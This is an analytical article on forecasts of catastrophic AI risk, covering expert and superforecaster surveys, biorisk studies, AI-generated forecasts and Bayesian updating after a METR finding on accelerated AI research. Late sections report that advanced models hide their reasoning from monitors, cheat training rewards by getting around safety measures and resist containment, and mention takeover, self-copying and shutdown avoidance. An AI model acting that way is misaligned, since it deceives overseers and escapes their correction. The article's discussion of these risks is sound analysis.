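In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would be large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

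Most experts and superforecasters expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this did not count as restricting a release because Anthropic had already released them.

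The speed of AI progress has a much smaller effect on experts' forecasts of everyday harm than on their forecasts of the worst outcomes. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion, about 50% more, if it is rapid.

The survey defines catastrophe only by deaths, so the definition leaves out a lasting tyranny. On a separate question, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay about the same.

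LEAP's forecasts show no sign that experts expect rapid AI progress to protect humanity from other dangers. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. With no assumption about progress, the figures are 10% and 5%. Both cases leave about five percentage points for all other causes.

This is only a rough calculation, because it subtracts one median from another. It also depends on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every possible cause of catastrophe that one without it was hard to imagine. Others thought dangers unrelated to AI would remain substantial.

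### How likely did the experts think rapid progress was?

The three rows of the table should fit together. If progress could only be slow or rapid, the overall risk P would be

P = w × R + (1 − w) × S

where w is the probability of rapid progress, R is the risk if progress is rapid, and S is the risk if it is slow. Solving for w gives

w = (P − S) / (R − S)

For 2050, the calculation is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 25%. The result is 24% for 2030 and 38% for 2100.

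No single person could consistently hold all three of these views, because the chance of rapid progress by 2030 doesn't depend on how far ahead one looks for a catastrophe. But the formula applies to one forecaster's answers, and the three medians may come from three different people. Suppose that three forecasters all think rapid and slow progress are equally likely:

| Forecaster | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
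|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| B | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| C | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| **Median** | **2%** | **10%** | **5%** |

The medians match LEAP's for 2100, and the formula turns them into a 38% chance of rapid progress, although all three forecasters said 50%.

The formula also leaves out moderate progress, which LEAP's first survey included as a third scenario. If moderate progress is more dangerous than slow progress, it accounts for some of the overall risk, and the chance of rapid progress must be lower than the formula gives.

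That first survey, in 2025, gives some idea of the missing weights. The average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. With those weights, LEAP's overall medians imply a risk under moderate progress of about 0.1% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 4.4% by 2100. All three figures fall between those for slow and rapid progress, so the panel's forecasts are at least roughly consistent.

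However, the 23% and 28% are not quite probabilities, because the survey asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The institute at first reported the answers as the chance of each scenario, and critics objected. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that AI becomes so capable that the whole panel chooses "rapid", and a 40% chance that nobody does. This forecaster's probability of rapid progress is 60%, but the forecaster is sure that the share choosing "rapid" will be either 0% or 100%.

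Critics also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious. It included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and it was the survey's slowest option, so anyone who expected AI to stall had to choose it.

One of the LEAP report's authors, writing in a personal capacity, replied that "best match" covers outcomes slower or faster than the ones described, and that some panel members thought the slow scenario had already come true. Asking about a future vote also gives the question a definite answer, so the institute can score and reward forecasts. The author initially defended presenting the results as probabilities, but the institute later changed the report to describe them as predicted shares of the panel.

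The critics were right about the vote shares, so the 23% is only loose evidence of how likely experts thought rapid progress was. Their complaint about the slow scenario is weaker now, at least outside robotics, because AI has solved hard mathematical problems that people could not. Neither objection removes the fivefold gap in the ninth survey, where experts directly estimated the probability of a catastrophe. But different experts may still picture very different systems when they read "rapid progress".

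The experts may also have underestimated the chance of rapid progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. AI did so in 2026. If the experts kept their risk forecasts for each scenario but raised the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 50%, the simple two-scenario formula would give a 3% risk by 2050 instead of 2%.

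### Biological risk: a condition that came true

Nobody can check the scenario forecasts yet, but AI had already met one of the conditions in an earlier study by the time its results came out. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

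The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in virus experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. But by April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already had. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%.

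Forecasters in a later study gave a much lower figure. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed that mark. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%. The two studies surveyed different people, so this is not a strict test of the first forecast. But the later study also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which if anything should have raised its estimate.

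The same forecasters predicted the outcome of a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people tried to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three tasks. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group did so, and the difference was not statistically significant.

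Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning this, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

AI matched expert virologists on a test, but evidently that did not mean it could enable novices to succeed in a laboratory. The experts in the first study may have inferred too much from the test score. People who expect an ability to arrive after 2030, but are asked to imagine it in 2026, may also imagine the other abilities they expect AI to have after 2030.

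However, if the groups were about equal in size, only around five people succeeded in one and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. It also did not test newer models or include skilled users. Parry and colleagues report that the forecasters said they would raise their median risk estimate to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without.

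Experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, the median risk rose from 0.3% to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if developers also kept model weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety rules), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If the experts are right, forecasting biological risk requires forecasting safeguards as well as AI capabilities.

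### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing weekly risk forecasts by AI models on its dashboard, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*. According to the dashboard, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The institute chose the models used at launch, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). AIRO reports the median of their forecasts.

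The models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The LEAP experts' figures were 0.3%, 2% and 5%. The 2030 estimates are fairly close, but the models' later estimates are well over double the experts'.

AIRO also measures how the risk forecasts depend on AI progress. Each model predicted the best ECI score on March 10, 2027, and the median prediction was 176. Each then assumed that the score would equal its own 75th percentile, which by its own forecast had a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. Under that assumption, the forecast risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

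That is far less than LEAP's twelvefold difference for 2030, but LEAP also compares a much larger difference in progress. AIRO's question is about a somewhat higher score six months ahead, while LEAP's compares a helpful assistant with AI that outperforms the best humans. A small surprise can still matter if it comes early, and the record ECI score had reached 174 in November, with four months left.

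AI models' forecasts of catastrophe need separate scrutiny because the evidence for the models' accuracy comes from other kinds of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The benchmark covers topics such as economic data and events on prediction markets, where the institute can soon check forecasts, unlike forecasts of catastrophe by 2050.

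Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes even the benchmark result, because the institute compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024, a limitation the institute acknowledges. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The top-ranked system also came from Cassi AI, which combines several models and has its own method for finding information, so the system's success doesn't show that AIRO's models are equally accurate.

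AIRO's estimate of how risk depends on progress is its least tested part. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test the institute ran about a year earlier, in which AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the models had probably improved since then but were still worse than the top superforecasters. AI progress is also unusually hard to forecast, since both human and AI forecasters have kept underestimating it.

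The four models' forecasts aren't independent, either, because the models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and have access to the same human forecasts online. Even so, their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The companies also have a commercial interest in how dangerous AI seems, and a model with hidden aims might have a reason to understate the risk. There is no sign that commercial interests or hidden aims have distorted AIRO's figures, but good scores on economic questions couldn't rule that out.

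### Very small probabilities

The twelvefold difference for 2030 depends on how small the median risk after slow progress is, at 0.08%. If that median had been 0.2%, the risk after rapid progress would have been five times the risk after slow progress, as it is for the later dates.

People's answers to such questions can depend heavily on the format. In an earlier survey by the institute, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. The median was one in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when people answered with odds of one in some number and were shown examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

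Experts and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, and the institute is testing how much the format affects LEAP's answers. But they can also disagree widely. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, while another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. A change in the median from 0.3% to 0.2% is small compared with that spread.

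### Would slower progress reduce the risk by as much?

LEAP's figures are forecasts of the risk if progress turns out to be rapid (10%) or slow (2%). Worlds with rapid progress may be dangerous for other reasons, such as a race between AI companies, so the figures do not mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk by that much.

An extreme example reproduces LEAP's figures for 2100 even though speed does no harm at all. Suppose a race is as likely as not, and that the risk of catastrophe is 11% with a race and 1% without one, whatever the pace of progress. Suppose also that progress is rapid in 90% of the worlds with a race and 10% of those without:

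- **Rapid progress:** nine in ten of these worlds have a race, so the average risk is 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%.
- **Slow progress:** one in ten of these worlds has a race, so the average risk is 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%.

In this example, slowing progress without ending the race would not reduce the risk, but an agreement that ended the race would reduce it to 1%, even if progress stayed rapid.

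The link between speed and risk is probably partly causal, since forecasters on both sides wrote that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt. But LEAP's figures can't separate that effect from the effects of a race, weak regulation or anything else that tends to come with rapid progress. The figures could also understate the danger from speed if progress is rapid partly because AI turns out to be easy to control.

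Forecasters could get closer to the causal effect by comparing rapid and slow progress while holding other conditions fixed, such as whether there is a race. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but manageable for AI models. Alexander reports that at least one company already tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI models' causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

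## Should news of faster progress change a risk estimate, and has it?

The LEAP experts put the risk after rapid progress at five times the risk after slow progress. A forecaster who agrees with them should still raise an overall estimate only when progress is faster than expected, not every time a company announces an impressive model, because the estimate already includes a guess about how fast AI will improve.

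### How far should an estimate move?

Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of rapid progress, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a 70% chance of slow progress, with a 2% risk. The forecaster's overall estimate of the risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%.

Then a new model produces a result that is four times as likely in the rapid world as in the slow one. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability after new evidence, multiplies the odds of the rapid world by four, from 30:70 to 120:70. The probability of the rapid world rises to 63%, and the total risk rises to 0.63 × 10% + 0.37 × 2%, or about 7%.

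In general,

change in total risk = (w′ − w) × (R − S)

where w and w′ are the probabilities of rapid progress before and after the news, and R and S are the risks under rapid and slow progress. The estimate stays put if either bracket is close to zero. The table applies the same news to four forecasters.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure about speed | 30% → 63% | 4.4% → 7.1% |
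| Already expects rapid progress | 95% → 98.7% | 9.6% → 9.9% |
| Almost rules out rapid progress | 1% → 3.9% | 2.1% → 2.3% |
| Unsure about speed, but sees a 5% risk either way | 30% → 63% | 5% → 5% |

A forecaster who almost rules out rapid progress should still change their mind if surprises keep coming. Three independent results of this strength would multiply the odds by 64 and raise a 1% chance of rapid progress to 39%. But results from the same few models are rarely independent.

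By the same rule, a forecaster should lower the risk estimate when a result that would suggest rapid progress doesn't appear. Suppose the result had an 80% chance of appearing if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it is slow. If it doesn't appear, the forecaster who began at 30% should lower the chance of rapid progress to about 10% and the total risk to 2.8%. Averaged over the chances that the result does and doesn't appear, the expected risk after the news is still 4.4%. So a forecaster who already expects next year's news to raise their estimate should raise it now.

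News about speed alone can never raise this forecaster's estimate above 10%, the risk if progress is rapid. A higher estimate would require evidence about the danger itself, such as a discovery that models hide their aims. Good results from safety research could lower the 10%. Some news is evidence about both speed and danger. For example, if progress is faster because AI is doing more of the research, people may also have less control over the result.

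### How surprising has progress been?

The best record of what people expected comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

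| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

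Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results was two to four times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one. The real figure is much lower because all four stem from the same improvement in language models.

Forecasters continued to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel was less optimistic. The best model had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December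 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054, which was 28 years too late. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two reasons for these misses. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so the forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread how benchmark scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can precede a rapid climb.

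A forecaster who had extended the recent trend would have been less surprised. Similarly, individual participants in the tournament did no better than a formula that extrapolated the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Progress that stays on trend is therefore new information mainly for people who doubted the trend.

Leaders of AI companies were the main group that overestimated progress, but only slightly. According to Todd, developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

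Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, which matters for risk. Todd agrees that the effect has been small. People who expected AI to become very capable but change the world slowly have so far been wrong only about its abilities. For them, the benchmark surprises are strong evidence about how soon AI will be able to do something, but weak evidence about how much effect that will have.

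### Were the accurate forecasters more worried?

The correlations between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the participants who foresaw AI progress had also seen more danger, their record might have been a reason to trust them on the danger.

Experts forecast the AI benchmarks more accurately than superforecasters did, but given this result, that doesn't establish that their much higher estimates of catastrophic AI risk were right. A superforecaster's record on ordinary questions also doesn't give special authority to a low estimate.

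Overall, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, but the accuracy scores cover all 38 questions, including those on nuclear weapons and green technology, so they don't isolate skill at forecasting AI. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They were closer to the truth on AI but further from it on climate. For instance, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50.

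Many of the questions were also about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that hardly moved. Thirty-eight such questions do a poor job of separating skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and they could miss a modest link between skill and worry. Short-run forecasting skill, even if measured perfectly, might not carry over to forecasts for 2100. The next large batch of questions closes in 2030 and will test longer forecasts. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

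The accuracy study also compares later outcomes with risk estimates from 2022, so it can't show whether anyone became more worried when AI beat their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

### Was speed what the two sides disagreed about?

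In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why the disagreement persisted. It recruited 11 "concerned" experts and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify where they differ. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

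The two groups agreed on one important aspect of speed, the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The median sceptic put it at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%.

Under the updating rule, news of progress would do little to close the gap. Take a sceptic who held both of that group's median views. Even if all of the 0.12% risk comes from worlds with such powerful AI, learning that this AI was certain to arrive would raise the sceptic's estimate only to 0.13%. A concerned participant with the median views of the concerned group would go from 20% to about 23%. News that powerful AI would come very early could matter more, because an early arrival would leave more of the century for something to go wrong.

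The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. Progress in most AI abilities and near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute expected that answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

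The institute identified four main sources of disagreement:

- how long AI will take to go far beyond humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would be hard even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

So the two groups disagreed partly about how fast things would change after AI matches most human work. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were much closer on the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. These outcomes included extinction and large falls in population or well-being.

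The two groups' answers came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, though many said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. The concerned group reasoned from cases in which a more intelligent species drove others extinct, as humans did with many large mammals.

One commenter on the institute's summary argued that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory because there is no precedent to cite. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against such an argument. This reply would be stronger if the sceptics had been a random sample of good forecasters. The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the size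 of their disagreement is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

### The same people, nine months later

LEAP is a better test of whether people revise their views, because it surveys the same panel repeatedly. Its eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, repeated a question from the first survey about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Forecasters answered on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who completed both surveys, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

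| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their estimates about twice as much as the experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. This is roughly what the updating rule predicts, because the superforecasters had expected less progress, so the news surprised them more. The public had expected even less but barely changed their estimates. Perhaps they followed the news less closely or gave benchmark results less weight.

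Most individual changes were small. About three-quarters of the forecasters stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

Even the revised forecasts soon looked too slow. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

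These forecasters raised their expectations of AI's importance, which doesn't necessarily mean they expect more danger. A cure for most diseases and a devastating war could reach the same level on the scale. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The panel's ninth survey did include risk forecasts, but they give the level of concern at only one moment, so they don't show whether it has changed.

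At least one group has revised its own risk estimate. Biosecurity forecasters lowered theirs after learning that AI had not helped novices in a laboratory. Unlike most news about AI progress, that evidence bore directly on whether AI could do harm.

### Reactions to METR's finding

The November 2026 finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, probably because of AI, was a natural experiment in how forecasters update their estimates. Many of them read the same document in the same week and published their interpretations.

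Cotra made one of the largest updates, calling the finding the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years and ranking it well above the attack by unreleased AI models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2023 sceptics would probably have ranked the attack higher, since they wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour more than evidence of fast progress.

The AI Futures Project kept revising its forecast dates in 2026. Its scenario *AI 2027* has AI going from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, faster progress in coding had moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland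 and Halstead, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

A much bigger change came less than three months later, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

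Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, fewer than 4% of the futures simulated by the project's own model had AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then applied Bayes' rule by keeping only the futures that matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the speedup to have been only 1.2 times in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

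The February date has two problems. It assumes the speedup of 1.7 times is correct, although METR's range for the overall pace was wide enough to include much smaller speedups. And when the actual result falls among the most extreme few per cent of a model's predictions, the model may be wrong, and if it is, its surviving simulations are a poor guide too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and said that the post might contain mistakes. Their overall forecast of some time in 2027 is less affected by these problems because several simpler methods support it.

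Mowshowitz's risk estimate hardly changed, because the big changes had come earlier. Mowshowitz argued that anyone making them in November must have misjudged the evidence before. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated in its documentation for Opus 5.5 a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and staff at the companies had been saying for months that progress was getting faster. Even so, some well-informed people were surprised. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

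Mowshowitz is right that a forecaster should respond to evidence when it first appears, but a large update doesn't always mean the earlier estimate was a mistake. The forecaster in the example above was reasonable both to start at 30% and to end at 63%. It also made sense to discount what Anthropic said about its own progress, then respond more strongly when unpaid outsiders reached a similar conclusion.

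Readers can't see most of the evidence METR relied on, so how strongly they should respond depends on how much they trust METR. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

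In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. This was below the AI Futures Project's figure, but not far from the estimates of the people who had updated most, even though he had updated least. He also worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Tom Davidson of Forethought separated two conclusions that people were running together. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a strong update towards AI fully automating AI research soon, but only a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion after that. An explosion needs a feedback loop with three links, and METR's finding bears on each differently:

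- **More capable AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before.
- **More labour produces more research, even without more computing power.** The finding counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but a shortage of computing power could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace.
- **More research produces more capable AI.** Davidson thinks this link is a bit stronger than before, because some of the speedup came from progress being easier than expected.

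Someone who shares Davidson's view and thinks most of the danger lies in a fast transition should change their estimate of when a catastrophe might happen more than their estimate of whether one will.

### When the evidence is about danger

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, was unusual in giving a number for the risk itself. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his view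 had changed because of METR's finding and because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

If developers went at full speed and every takeover involved superintelligence, these figures (a one-year takeover risk of more than 10% and a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives in that year) would imply a takeover risk of over 30% once it arrived. If Christiano had thought superintelligence just as dangerous but only 3% likely to arrive within the year, the one-year risk would have been about 1%. An earlier expected arrival can therefore raise the near-term risk estimate tenfold without any change in how dangerous Christiano thinks superintelligence would be. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) also summarises Christiano as seeing a 50% chance of a disastrous end if developers press ahead as fast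 as they can.

Part of Christiano's case is that the companies' security is too weak to stop a rival from stealing their methods, and that fixing it would take at least several months. If a company slowed down for safety, a rival that had stolen its methods could overtake it. On this view, faster progress makes superintelligence more dangerous as well as earlier, because it could arrive before the security is fixed.

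Some staff at the leading companies have become more worried for reasons that outsiders can't check. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers.

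Much of this evidence is about danger rather than speed. According to Mills's sources, some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or show the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. More capable models have also become better at cheating to earn rewards in training, including by getting around safety measures. In the example at the start of this section, such findings would raise the 10% risk in the rapid world, which news about speed could not do.

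Mills's anonymous sources don't amount to a survey, so nobody can tell what share of staff agree with them, and worried staff have more reason to speak to a journalist. Some of the sources think the problems can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that it had already delayed training a recent model so that it could improve security.

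### A general factor of doom?

People who expect AGI soon often also expect it to go badly. In online debates, some call this pattern a "general factor of doom" and suspect that a pessimistic temperament produces both beliefs. Others think the two beliefs are logically connected.

There are good reasons to link short timelines with higher risk. A short timeline leaves less time to prepare, and it may share a cause with other pessimistic forecasts. If current methods are likely to produce AGI with little warning, then AGI will probably come early, the transition will probably be fast, and developers may get only one chance to make it safe.

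Other beliefs that often come with short timelines are harder to derive from them, such as the belief that no accident would change how governments behave, or that someone will always put vast resources into building AGI despite serious efforts to prevent it. A person could expect AGI by 2028 and still think that a frightening failure in 2027 would lead to a treaty. Some of this pessimism might come from a general belief that institutions are hard to steer, which has little to do with how fast AI is improving.

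Faster progress can also go with lower risk in some respects. If AI becomes useful to researchers early, it brings AGI forward but also spreads the transition over more time. Someone who expects AGI soon for this reason should be a little less worried about a sudden jump.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants in its 2022 tournament who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of biological risk and of the use of nuclear weapons. This is some evidence of a shared outlook behind the estimates. Short AI timelines can explain only part of the correlation, to the extent that AI might help someone make a pathogen or start a war. Those participants may also have a low opinion of governments, which would be a reasonable basis for worrying about all three risks. Or some people may simply give higher numbers whenever a question is about disaster. The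 correlation alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The fivefold gap between LEAP's risk estimates for slow and rapid progress is some evidence that temperament isn't the whole explanation, since we would expect a general pessimist to give high estimates for both.

Social influence is another possible cause. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the most informative questions for both groups in the 2023 collaboration was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Following peers is sensible if they have evidence of their own, but it leads to double counting if they are all reacting to the same thing. In November 2026, Cotra, Christiano and the AI Futures Project all cited METR's finding, and Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on the essay about it. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than three separate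 judgements would be.

When people discuss AI risk in detail, they treat the speed of progress and the danger as separate questions. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo gave a better than even chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan. They also disagreed about how well future AI systems will treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice. News about the pace of progress could bring their timelines together without resolving that disagreement.

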